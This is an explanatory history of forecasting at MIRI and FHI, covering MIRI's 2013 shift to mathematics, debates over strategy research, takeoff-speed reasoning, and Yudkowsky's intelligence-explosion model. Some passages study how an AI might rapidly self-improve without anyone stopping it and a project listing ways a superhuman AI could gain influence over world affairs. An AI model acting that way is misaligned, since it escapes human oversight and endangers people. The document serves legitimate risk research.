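# AI Impacts and the forecasting work that continued around MIRI after 2013

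## What MIRI was and what its forecasting was for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks from artificial intelligence more capable than humans. Until January 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, or Singularity Institute for short. Part of its work was forecasting when machines will match people across most intellectual tasks and what will happen to their abilities after that. MIRI moved most of its research effort to mathematics in 2013, but people in and around it continued forecasting, and from 2014 they also did so through a separate project, AI Impacts.

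### The Singularity Institute up to 2012

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher without a university post, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000. By MIRI's own account, its first aim was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to reject that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of how to build a very capable system whose goals are good for people, which he called Friendly AI and researchers now call alignment. This gave the institute a reason to forecast, because it wanted to finish its safety work before powerful AI existed and did not know when that would be.

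For some years, though, the institute spent most of its effort on other things. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its move from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area to February 2005, and the first Singularity Summit, a one-day public conference at Stanford University, to May 2006. (Futurists use "singularity" to mean the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and the future becomes very hard to foresee.) The Summit took place every year until 2012. It drew about 1,000 people a year, according to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), with speakers such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Peter Norvig.

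The institute also taught rationality, by which it meant using probability theory, decision theory and cognitive science to reason better. Yudkowsky wrote about a million words of essays about it, and in February 2009 he set up LessWrong, an online community for discussing it. In 2011 the institute ran two rationality camps. Its leaders thought such training was useful for problems as difficult as those of advanced AI. They also valued the rationality community for practical reasons, describing it in the plan as "a critical source of funding and talent".

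The research was thin by academic standards. *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, a comparison that a LessWrong member made to decide where to donate, listed 15 papers by the institute for those three years and found only one citation to any of them. The institute was small, with three salaried people in 2008 and 2009 and revenue of $426,000 and $628,000 in those years. In October 2009 it launched The Uncertain Future, a forecasting website where visitors could build their own model of how future technologies would develop and get a probability that AI would arrive.

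The institute's plan of August 2011 made forecasting a stated research task. To estimate the current level of risk from AI, the institute would "estimate prospects for AGI development" and build detailed models of the pathways to an intelligence explosion. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones, at a growing rate.

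Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April 2011, did much of the work on that plan. He said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he spent over a hundred hours on it, working with everyone in the organisation. By November 2011 he was running the institute. Forecasting interested him personally, and he wrote several of the institute's 2013 posts on the subject, including "When Will AI Be Created?".

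Under Muehlhauser the institute gave up everything except research. In 2012 it moved its rationality training to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and in December of that year it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate institution. Because the two institutions had confusingly similar names, the institute agreed to change its own. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January 2013 and explained that it was bland because researchers had said in the institute's market research that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan".

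Carl Shulman was a staff researcher at MIRI who worked mostly on how the arrival of advanced AI would go. Katja Grace wrote a report on progress in algorithms, which MIRI commissioned and published in 2013, and she later led AI Impacts. Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, became involved with MIRI through mathematics. MIRI (2013) lists him as one of four participants in its first research workshop, in November 2012, with Yudkowsky and two Google employees. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, MIRI's main partner in this work.

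### Expository, strategic and Friendly AI research

MIRI sorted its research into three kinds, and Muehlhauser defined them most clearly when he reviewed the work of 2013 for MIRI.

Expository research means writing up clearly what researchers already know but have not properly explained in print. Muehlhauser's example was "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a 2013 book chapter by him and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute. Salamon and Bostrom (2011) had outlined a piece called *The Intelligence Explosion* in a short abstract of the same title. They meant to state which assumptions make an intelligence explosion plausible, what evidence supports those assumptions, and why the matter is important. Such writing was needed because, as MIRI (2013) explained in its strategy for that year, some of the existing analysis was available only in mailing list archives or in conversation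 with the few people who had done it.

Strategic research is the study of how the future is likely to unfold and what people can do now to improve it. It includes forecasting and takes more new thinking and modelling than exposition does. One example is a study of past predictions of human-level AI by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala, who worked with MIRI. MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reported the main results. Many forecasters, in the 1950s as in the 2000s, had predicted human-level AI 15 to 25 years from when they were writing. There was also little sign that experts predicted any better than other people, which matters to anyone planning around an expert's date.

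Friendly AI research was MIRI's name for technical work on building a self-improving AI that stays stable and keeps humane values. One example came from a workshop in November 2012, where the four participants found a partial way around a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski had proved in 1936. The theorem shows that a formal language rich enough to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, which makes it harder to build a machine that can reason about the soundness of its own reasoning before it rewrites itself. Tarski had considered only true and false, but the participants let the system assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs.

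Muehlhauser admitted that these kinds were not sharply separated. He filed Yudkowsky's 2013 report on the intelligence explosion under strategy, though Yudkowsky presented it as an open problem in Friendly AI.

Strategic research had a practical purpose. The questions that people at the institute collected for it in *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of posts on LessWrong, include how feasible an "oracle" AI is (a system that only answers questions) and whether environmentalists could come to care about risks to human survival. The answers were meant to improve predictions about which way to nudge the future, so a forecast made for this purpose is worth the effort only if someone's decision depends on it.

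### When advanced AI arrives, and how fast it improves afterwards

Salamon and Bostrom opened their abstract by claiming that people may create broadly human-level AI this century, and that AI systems may far surpass humanity as a whole shortly thereafter. These two claims are independent. A person can believe that human-level AI is sixty years away but will then far surpass humanity within a week, or that it is ten years away but will then improve gradually for decades. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level, and people disagree about how fast and smooth it will be.

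The value of at least one of MIRI's plans depended on how soon human-level AI would arrive. In 2014, Muehlhauser intended to publish short descriptions of research projects for graduate students, many of whom were asking which questions they could usefully work on. A doctoral thesis takes perhaps five years, and becoming an established researcher takes several more. If human-level AI is forty years away, recruiting students is very worthwhile, because each of them may work on the problem for decades. If it is eight years away, most of their work would come too late, and the time would be better used helping people who already have the training.

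In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at FHI, considered how the speed of AI takeoff should affect safety work. They measured that speed as the time between the first near-human-level AI and one that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. This might take days, weeks or months in a fast takeoff, and years or decades in a slow one. They expected a slow takeoff to bring in far more safety work. Researchers would be able to study the actual systems, which could make their work several times more valuable, and a worried public might pay for perhaps hundreds of times as much of it as had been done before. They therefore argued that early safety researchers should concentrate on the fast case, where hardly anyone else will have time to help.

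An invented example illustrates how strong this reasoning is. Suppose researchers will have put in 100 years of labour by the critical moment if takeoff is fast, and 10,000 if it is slow. One extra year of work today adds 1 per cent to the total in the fast case and 0.01 per cent in the slow one. Someone who gives fast takeoff a probability of only 10 per cent should then expect a gain of 0.1 per cent from preparing for it (0.1 × 1) and 0.009 per cent from preparing for slow takeoff (0.9 × 0.01). The expected gain is about eleven times larger for fast takeoff, even though this person thinks it unlikely.

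The calculation assumes that adding 1 per cent to the work does the same amount of good in either world. That assumption fails if a fast takeoff is so dangerous that no feasible amount of early work would help, or if work done in advance is mostly useless without the real systems to test it on. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a later essay, contains a similar warning about dates. People deciding which timeline to prepare for have to consider both how much they could improve the outcome in each case and how likely things are to go well without them, and both change with the date.

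Cotton-Barratt and Ord added a qualification: researchers may reasonably assume a fast takeoff when choosing a technical problem, but not when choosing a strategy, because the strategy can change the takeoff's speed. Their example was "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. Safety researchers had argued against building it because it would be hard to understand and control. But its opacity might also make it worse at redesigning itself, and so make a fast takeoff less likely. Because Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered a slow takeoff much better, they thought the safety community should perhaps prefer neuromorphic AI.

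The meanings of "fast" and "slow" takeoff have varied. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) used "fast takeoff" for something like a breakthrough within a small group, and "slow takeoff" for a continuous acceleration across the broader economy or a large firm. He thought a slow takeoff more likely because he expected somebody to work out how to build a slightly worse AI before anybody built the full version, and the slightly worse one would already transform the world. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could still take little time, so two people who both expect a slow takeoff may expect quite different things.

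MIRI doubted that easily obtained evidence would settle either question. Muehlhauser listed timelines and takeoff speed among the variables that research had done little to resolve, and he guessed that it might take ten doctoral theses to get a "2:1 Bayesian update" on one of them. Such an update comes from evidence that is twice as likely under one hypothesis as under its rival, and it would raise a person's confidence from 50 per cent to 67 per cent.

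### Strategic work shared with Oxford

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005. In its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director and mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's longest-serving members. AI was one of several dangers on the programme of FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke. AI became a primary topic around January 2011, when FHI held its first conference explicitly on the subject. FHI closed on 16 April 2024 after its faculty at Oxford, by FHI's account, froze its hiring and fundraising.

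Both institutes counted LessWrong among their achievements. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that FHI had helped to start in 2006. From 2008 to 2010, FHI reported 34 book chapters and highlighted 22 journal articles, compared with the Singularity Institute's 15 papers. FHI's budget was roughly $711,000 in the one year that the LessWrong comparison covers. Much of FHI's output had nothing to do with AI, so these totals overstate its AI research. A Singularity Institute employee, commenting on the comparison, saw the two as complementary. FHI had Oxford's credibility and access to funding, while the Singularity Institute was free of the university system and could try odd things, such as recruiting people through Harry Potter fan fiction. In February 2013 Joshua Fox, a research associate of MIRI around that time, wrote in *The Singularity Wars* that FHI's work rivalled MIRI's and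 in some ways surpassed it.

Some of their shared strategic research took the form of joint papers. One was the study by Armstrong and Sotala. In another, from 2012, Shulman and Bostrom examined whether blind evolution having produced human intelligence shows that engineers can produce it too, a question closely related to timelines.

The rest went into Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He had begun a book in 2009 about risks to human survival in general, but the chapter on AI outgrew it. Participants in the January 2011 conference received an early manuscript, and the finished book appeared in 2014. MIRI's staff spent more than 100 hours in 2013 alone commenting on drafts, work that doesn't appear in any list of publications. At the end of that year, Muehlhauser still saw an "uncommonly large backlog" of strategic research that MIRI and its collaborators at FHI had completed but nobody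 had clearly explained.

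## Dividing a small research budget: MIRI's choice of mathematics in 2013

In 2013 MIRI could pay for so little research that a year of one researcher's time was a large share of what it had to spend. The amounts in the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) add up to about $1.66 million in donations from March 2013 to February 2014, including $525,000 in XRP, a cryptocurrency with an unstable price. MIRI ended the year with five full-time employees, of whom four ran the organisation and only one, Yudkowsky, did research.

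MIRI's leaders spent dozens of hours between January and March 2013 deciding how to use its effort, with advice from more than twenty outsiders. In April MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach and little expository research, and would put most of its research effort into the mathematics of Friendly AI. Strategic research, including forecasting, would get a minority of the research budget. MIRI still thought that more good strategic research would be very valuable, but doubted that it could buy much of it.

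### The reasons for preferring mathematics

MIRI argued that very few people knew enough about AI risk, and analysed it well enough, to do useful strategic research, and that newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis. Events in 2013 partly support this argument. Yudkowsky wrote his report on the intelligence explosion partly to help other researchers contribute, but MIRI still had to commission Grace's follow-up report on algorithms. MIRI could therefore pay for strategic research if it found the researcher and set the question.

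Unlike the lack of able people, the lack of written analysis was an obstacle MIRI could have reduced by writing more, but it decided against that in 2013. The exposition it could easily buy was basic introductions, and it thought enough of those existed. For the harder material, it was relying on Bostrom's forthcoming book.

MIRI also claimed a comparative advantage in Friendly AI theory, meaning that it would give up less other valuable work to do it than others would. Its evidence was that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory, and that its workshops had made it a hub for such research. This shows that MIRI was good at the theory, but not quite that it had a comparative advantage, since Yudkowsky was also one of the few people who could do strategic research. The argument is more convincing when other organisations are considered, because FHI was already studying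 strategy and Muehlhauser thought that nobody else would make progress on the mathematics if MIRI didn't.

In the Friendly AI section of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser judged that MIRI had published about as much progress on the subject in 2013 as from 2000 to 2012 combined. This did not surprise him, because MIRI had never before concentrated on publishing such work. The comparison can't show whether the same effort would have achieved more in forecasting. Any advantage mathematics had could also be temporary. In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI expected to prioritize policy and communications over research.

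Mathematics also seemed likely to win academic attention more easily. Strategic research crosses several disciplines, is speculative, and depends on assumptions that other researchers may reject, such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. A mathematician can take an interest in a clearly stated problem without accepting those assumptions. MIRI gave the example of a draft result it had posted on its blog. Within hours, Fields medalist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had read the draft and commented on it.

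Getting mathematicians to work on the problems was harder. MIRI held five workshops in 2013, attended by 35 researchers. Fifteen had doctorates, but only three held a university post at assistant professor level or above, and almost all were under thirty. Muehlhauser wrote that the workshops had led to less independent work than he had hoped. The researchers MIRI most wanted complained to him most often that its work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand. MIRI also had difficulty attracting senior people to strategic research, and professors were not asking it which strategy papers to write. MIRI was probably right that mathematics attracts academics more easily, but the difference was smaller than the Gowers episode suggests.

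At a meeting in October 2013, Muehlhauser gave a further reason for funding mathematics. Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called the meeting because MIRI's strategy often puzzled him when he discussed it with Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser says that technical problems attract the cleverest people more easily than strategic ones do, and that he wants those people to think about strategy as well. He was starting a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence* and bringing in some of the workshop participants.

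His best example was Christiano, who had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano became interested in the subject through the puzzle of using cryptography to confine an AI. He then spent more than 200 hours talking to Shulman, and Muehlhauser came to regard him as one of the most useful strategists in the field. This shows that a mathematician can become a strategist this way, but one case is little evidence of how many others will. Steinhardt thought the argument oversimplified, since people have different relevant skills and mathematicians may not have the best ones for this work.

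The change pleased donors too. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 why they gave, and about half of the roughly 35 who replied mentioned the new technical focus. The survey covered only people who had given, so it would have missed anyone the change had put off.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, who was not on MIRI's staff, had attended its 2010 workshop on decision theory and contributed to much of the progress that followed. Muehlhauser had asked for his comments during the planning for 2013. Around September of that year, they argued about the outcome on LessWrong, in the comments on an older post by Dai, *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane*. Dai complained that MIRI was making "a big push to popularize FAI [Friendly AI] work" but almost no effort to interest people in strategy.

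Dai thought that far too few talented people were working on strategy and saw no harm in attracting more, but he could see harm in attracting people to Friendly AI research. Someone drawn to the field by a Friendly AI problem might find that solving it required making AI more capable, and might then work on that instead. Powerful AI would arrive sooner, leaving less time for every other way of reducing the danger.

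Muehlhauser replied that "almost no efforts" was wrong. He had written a series on strategy for LessWrong and was publishing strategic analyses and expert interviews on MIRI's blog. He was also supervising other work that was still unpublished. MIRI had paid Shulman's salary for years, and most of its publications were about strategy. Dai conceded that he followed LessWrong more closely than MIRI's blog and had underestimated how much strategy work there was.

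Muehlhauser also expected Friendly AI research itself to answer some strategic questions, such as how hard the problem is, what kinds of researchers it needs and how much of it outsiders could do. He compared this to starting a risky business, where some analysis beforehand is sensible, but at some point the founders have to start building the product to learn things they can't learn from analysis. When Dai asked what MIRI had learned this way, Muehlhauser answered "Very little so far" and added that MIRI had not been doing it for long.

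Muehlhauser argued that even if Friendly AI proved extremely hard, an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it would be better than one with 40. Dai wasn't sure. An AI whose goals are nearly right might be worse than one indifferent to people, because a small error in humane values could lead it to maximise suffering. If so, partial progress on Friendly AI might be harmful, and the case for mathematics would depend on a strategic question that nobody had answered.

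They also disagreed about how hard it was to find new strategic ideas. Muehlhauser believed that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few others had already found most of the easy ones. MIRI's strategy meetings quickly reached arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for five years or more and that, as far as Muehlhauser knew, nobody had written down. Dai thought it was crazy to leave them unwritten. Other researchers could not use or check them, so he wanted outsiders to start from whatever was public, even if they rediscovered some of what the insiders knew.

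Muehlhauser agreed that the arguments should be in print, but said that paying Yudkowsky and Shulman more would not make them write faster. Paying other people to talk to them and write up the notes had mostly failed. It had worked better when he did the writing himself, but he was busy running MIRI. He then lowered his standards and offered to post some "quick and dirty" thoughts on LessWrong to see whether they started a useful discussion. He later reported that the experiment seemed to have failed.

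### What MIRI kept, and what it cost in hours

MIRI still did a good deal of strategic research in 2013. It planned for Shulman to spend nearly all of the year on it, and Yudkowsky spent most of January to March on his intelligence explosion report. Together, that is slightly more than half of their combined working time for the year. The April statement gives no percentage for the "minority" that strategy was to receive, and MIRI expected a mathematics workshop to cost only about $5,000. The change of direction may therefore have been less drastic in its first year than the announcement suggested.

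In February 2014 Muehlhauser counted MIRI's 2013 publications on strategy and exposition as one group. MIRI had published four papers itself, including Grace's report and a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen on predicting AI when so little is known. Four more papers were meant for journals, including one by Shulman and Bostrom on selecting embryos for intelligence. Four chapters appeared in an academic book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, but they date from 2011 and 2012, before the new plan. The rest were nine in-depth analyses on the blog, including "When Will AI Be Created?", fourteen short ones and sixteen interviews with experts. Only some of this work was forecasting. Other pieces dealt with computer security, the ethics of scientists, or how to reason about tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

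Muehlhauser also estimated how many hours the blog pieces had taken. The totals in the table are his estimates multiplied by the number of pieces, with "a few hours" for interviews counted as three to five.

| Type of piece | Published in 2013 | Staff hours for each | Total staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert interview | 16 | A few | About 50 to 80 |
| Short analysis | 14 | 5 to 25 | 70 to 350 |
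| In-depth analysis | 9 | 10 to 60 | 90 to 540 |

All 39 pieces together took between about 200 and 1,000 hours, at most half a year's work for one person. For comparison, one mathematical paper from the same year, on how an AI could trust the successors it builds, took about two months of a researcher's time.

Interviews seem to have drawn more readers for the time MIRI spent on them than in-depth analyses did, though this comparison leaves out the experts' time. An in-depth analysis could take as long as a dozen or more interviews, yet the interview with Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, an expert on computer chips, drew about 13,500 page views, compared with 15,500 for "When Will AI Be Created?", the most-read piece of the year. Interviews also did only some of the jobs that Muehlhauser wanted done. They were good for meeting researchers and learning what they thought, but they could not replace an analysis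 that collected and weighed evidence from many sources.

MIRI knew more about how much time its work took than about what the work achieved. In the operations part of *2013 in Review* (2013), Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI had started to track staff hours with software that year, but admitted that it had made little progress on measuring results. He judged the value of each kind of work from his own impressions and a few conversations with people who followed MIRI closely. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) was shorter than the five-part review of 2013, partly because the earlier review had taken more effort than it was worth.

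### Ten doctoral theses for one update

Muehlhauser was less satisfied with what the research had taught MIRI about the future. The Esmaeilzadeh interview, for example, was about "dark silicon", the parts of a chip that must stay off to prevent overheating. It only slightly changed MIRI's view of how long chips would keep improving. Because such changes were small, Muehlhauser estimated that a single 2:1 Bayesian update on AI timelines or takeoff speed might take ten doctoral theses.

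The effect of an update is easiest to calculate in odds. Bayes' rule says that

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio in a 2:1 update is 2. Suppose that someone gives a 50 per cent probability to human-level AI arriving before 2050. The odds are 1:1. Evidence with a ratio of 2:1 in favour changes them to 2:1, which is a probability of two in three, or 67 per cent. If the evidence points the other way, the probability falls to 33 per cent. A second independent update in favour would raise 67 per cent to 80, a third would raise it to 89 and a fourth to 94. At ten theses each, and with five years for a thesis, one update takes 50 years of student labour and near-certainty takes 200.

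Whether forecasting is a good use of money depends on how much money the forecast will guide. A funder might have to choose between two programmes, one of which helps only if AI arrives before 2050 and the other only if it arrives later. If the probability of arrival before 2050 is 50 per cent, either choice is equally likely to be right. After a 2:1 update, the funder can follow the evidence and be right two times in three, so each dollar does a third more good on average. If a student costs $50,000 a year, ten theses cost $2.5 million, and the update is worth its cost once the funder has more than $7.5 million to spend on the programmes. That was about four and a half years of MIRI's income, though a large foundation might spend it in months.

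The same update may also be worth nothing, because someone who starts at 90 per cent for early AI and receives 2:1 evidence against it still ends up at 82 per cent and would choose the same programme. The evidence is most useful to people who are nearly undecided between programmes.

So Muehlhauser's estimate, though only a guess, is a reason for more people to work on these questions instead of one small institute trying to settle them alone. Everyone who has to plan around AI can use the answer, and universities would pay for many of the theses. Muehlhauser himself called for more researchers, writing that because the stakes were so high, people would have to accept that long-term forecasting is hard and then try harder. He also thought it was worth learning facts from relevant fields, even without knowing which would matter, because this probably improves a person's intuitions. That was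 partly why he listened to so many non-fiction audiobooks.

### The plan for 2014

Muehlhauser therefore planned for MIRI to start few large strategic projects of its own in 2014. It would write up what it and FHI already knew, which took less effort than new research, and describe open questions so that others could study them. This brought him closer to Dai, who had wanted more strategic research done in public and more outsiders doing it.

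He proposed that MIRI decide what to write first by talking to intelligent critics who resembled the people it wanted to influence, such as AI researchers and very large donors. MIRI would write pieces answering their objections, then go back to see whether the objections remained. If they did, MIRI might discover that its own reasoning was at fault. He also planned to publish at least four interviews a month, up from fewer than three in the second half of 2013, and to produce a reading guide to *Superintelligence* so that more people would finish the book.

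The open questions were mainly for graduate students. Some supervisors had told Muehlhauser that finding good student projects took a lot of time and that ready-made proposals would help. He knew of one clear success, Nick Beckstead's philosophy dissertation on the importance of shaping the far future, which Beckstead had written partly because of conversations with FHI. Two other students were at earlier stages of theses influenced by conversations with FHI or MIRI.

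One of the resulting proposals shows what he had in mind. In *Project guide*, Grace and Muehlhauser asked for a list of concrete ways in which an AI that outperforms humans in every intellectual job might gain influence over world affairs. They said the project would suit someone with broad knowledge of methods in computer science and robotics, and warned that only a narrow range of journals would be likely to publish it. They also told researchers to change the suggested methods as they saw fit.

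Other organisations used this work. In January 2015, AI Impacts held a workshop on futures in which power is spread among many AI systems or their owners. It published the ideas from it as *List of multipolar research projects*, with a reference to Muehlhauser's list of strategy questions. His list of possible strategic projects also contributed to *Research survey*, a guide to useful topics for people seeking grants to study the future impact of AI.

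## Modelling an intelligence explosion: Yudkowsky's 2013 report

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in a series of blog posts about what would happen once machines could do AI research. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself so quickly that it soon left everyone else behind. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up, with many machines and firms sharing the growth. People later called the exchange the AI-Foom debate, "foom" being slang for the sudden leap Yudkowsky expected. Neither man persuaded the other, and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn their disagreement into a research problem with equations and data.

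### The disagreement with Hanson

Hanson imagined a society of emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of scanned human brains. If such copies existed, anyone with money could add skilled workers almost at once by buying computers and running more copies. Hanson calculated that the world economy might then double in between a month and a year, instead of about fifteen years.

Yudkowsky thought that this left out the most important possibilities. A given amount of computing power could run more minds, but it could also run faster, larger or better-designed ones, and he expected more from each of those. He summarised his guess about the returns as

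quantity < (size, speed) < quality.

Speed matters more than quantity because some work has to happen in sequence. One person working for ten years can build each discovery on the last much better than ten people working for one year can. Quality matters most because no number of chimpanzees can match one human's intellectual work.

Hanson distrusted this reasoning because it relied on quantities that nobody had measured. He thought people should test new concepts on familiar matters, where they have plenty of data, before applying them to the distant future. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote in 2008. When he read a draft of the report, he said that leaving a factor out of a formal model did not mean he thought it negligible, since every model leaves out important factors. Yudkowsky accepted this, but answered that faster, larger and better minds would all increase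 growth, so leaving them out made Hanson's estimates predictably too low.

Yudkowsky was probably right about the direction of the error, but he could not say how large it was and conceded that he had too little data to offer figures like Hanson's.

### Fermi's pile and the number k

Yudkowsky saw the dispute as fundamentally about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much an AI gains by using its current abilities to improve itself. It might rewrite its algorithms, rent more computers or design faster ones. To show how much depends on these returns, he described the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

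When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms is called k. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if k is above 1, it grows exponentially. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. He let it climb for 28 minutes, or 14 doublings, which is a 16,000-fold increase.

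The growth was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late, from the fragments of atoms that have already split. The neutrons released immediately, called "prompt" neutrons, gave a k of only 0.9946, so the pile could not grow without the late ones. With a prompt k of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times in two minutes.

The time each gain takes to produce the next therefore matters as much as the size of the gain. An AI that needs a new chip factory must wait years, while one that rewrites its own code may wait only minutes. Yudkowsky compared an investment that returns 100 times the stake in a year with one that returns 1.001 times the stake in an hour. Someone who reinvests in the second every hour will multiply the stake more than 6,000-fold in a year.

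Yudkowsky did not claim that an AI would behave like uranium. He used k to set out three views of what AI will do.

In the "intelligence fizzle", k is less than 1. Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step of progress, so an AI that puts in an amount of work w might gain only log(w). If w is 1,000 and the logarithm is natural, the first gain is 6.908. Adding this gain to the original effort gives log(1,006.908), or 6.9146. Adding 6.9146 to the original effort instead gives the same result to four decimal places. Reinvestment therefore raises the return by about 0.1 per cent, and repeating it adds almost nothing. In this world, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy, and would not be worth their cost.

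Returns can be much better than logarithmic and still add up to a limited total. If a first gain of 1 leads to a second gain of 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, the total approaches 10 but never passes it. If each gain is instead 1.1 times the one before, the total grows without limit. After 50 gains, the first total is 9.95 and the second is about 1,164. The difference between 0.9 and 1.1 might still be hard to detect in the first few rounds.

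In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy already has many clever people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown at a roughly steady exponential rate for decades. On this view, one AI adds little to the efforts of seven billion people, and growth speeds up gradually as machines do more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed this position roughly to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

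In the "intelligence explosion", prompt k is far above 1. People invented farming, science and computers but could not use these inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so Yudkowsky expected it to grow much faster than any human economy.

### Extrapolating a trend or explaining it

History does not show which of these is right, because different kinds of effort have produced very different growth. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in strength. Intel, by contrast, spent exponentially more on research and got chips whose power grew faster than the spending. Yudkowsky concluded that there was no single law of returns, and he wanted models of the causes behind each curve, which economists call microfoundations.

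Hanson preferred what psychologists call the outside view. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by asking when they finished last year than by imagining this year's trips in detail, because detailed plans make them too optimistic. Hanson applied this to AI by comparing it with earlier changes in the rate of growth: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From their pattern, he estimated that the next change would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double in somewhere between a week and a month.

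Yudkowsky appealed instead to the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s, economists knew that higher inflation regularly came with lower unemployment. When the American central bank let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the relation changed. Lucas's critique was that a trend may hold only while people keep behaving as they did when economists observed it. To predict the effects of a new policy, economists have to model the behaviour that produced the trend.

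Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, shows why this matters for AI. Suppose that human researchers double computing speed every 18 months. If the researchers are themselves programs, the first doubling makes them twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on. The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... = 36 months,

after which speed would be infinite. The same argument works as an equation. Let y be the amount of research time that the researchers have experienced, and let computing speed grow as e^y. If they think at the speed of their computers, then dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −log(c − t), where c is a constant, and it becomes infinite when the time t reaches c.

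Yudkowsky did not expect a literal infinity, since physical limits would intervene. He also expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. His point was that a doubling time measured with human researchers can't be expected to hold when the researchers are machines. When he put this to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Kurzweil suggested that improving chips might become harder at exactly the rate at which machines became smarter, which would keep the trend in place. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match so exactly.

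Yudkowsky also objected that everyone who took the outside view chose a different set of past cases. Hanson chose changes in economic growth, Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and an online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Causal models have a similar weakness, because several can fit the same few facts and give different forecasts. Yudkowsky admitted this, but thought that people could at least check a proposed cause against evidence, whereas they had no way to settle which past cases were the right ones. The critique is a good reason to doubt that a trend will continue once AI does much of the research, but it doesn't show what the new trend will be.

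### The case for a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky's own forecast depended on an AI being able to improve itself greatly by doing better computer science than its makers, and to do so quickly with computers it already had or could rent. The improvement also had to continue until the AI was far more capable than people, and the AI then had to be able to turn its intelligence into power over the physical world. He assumed throughout that the AI was trying to improve as fast as possible and that nobody was stopping it, to separate the question of returns from questions of safety and politics.

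His main evidence for large returns was human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' and use about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Natural selection tends to favour using energy where it adds most to survival and reproduction. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, better brain designs would have done the same work with less tissue, and brains would have shrunk. They grew, so the better designs must have made additional tissue more worthwhile.

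Yudkowsky put about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the later ones should have taken much longer.

This comparison could mislead if natural selection acted more strongly on intelligence in the later period. It may have done so as our ancestors became cleverer, since people compete with their wits more than scorpions do. Yudkowsky thought this very likely, but argued that it left little room for sharply falling returns. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s in a population of N has a probability of about 2s of spreading to everyone, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With s at 3 per cent and N at 100,000, the probability is 6 per cent and the time is 768 generations. With s at 0.3 per cent, they are 0.6 per cent and about 7,700 generations.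 If improvements to the brain had become ten times less useful, evolution would have almost stopped producing them.

The formula measures success in having children, though, and a slightly cleverer person may win a far better mate without being much better at anything an AI would need to do. Yudkowsky conceded that this would weaken his argument. Human evolution is good evidence against the claim that each step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, at least up to the human level, but weaker evidence about higher levels, where there is nothing to observe.

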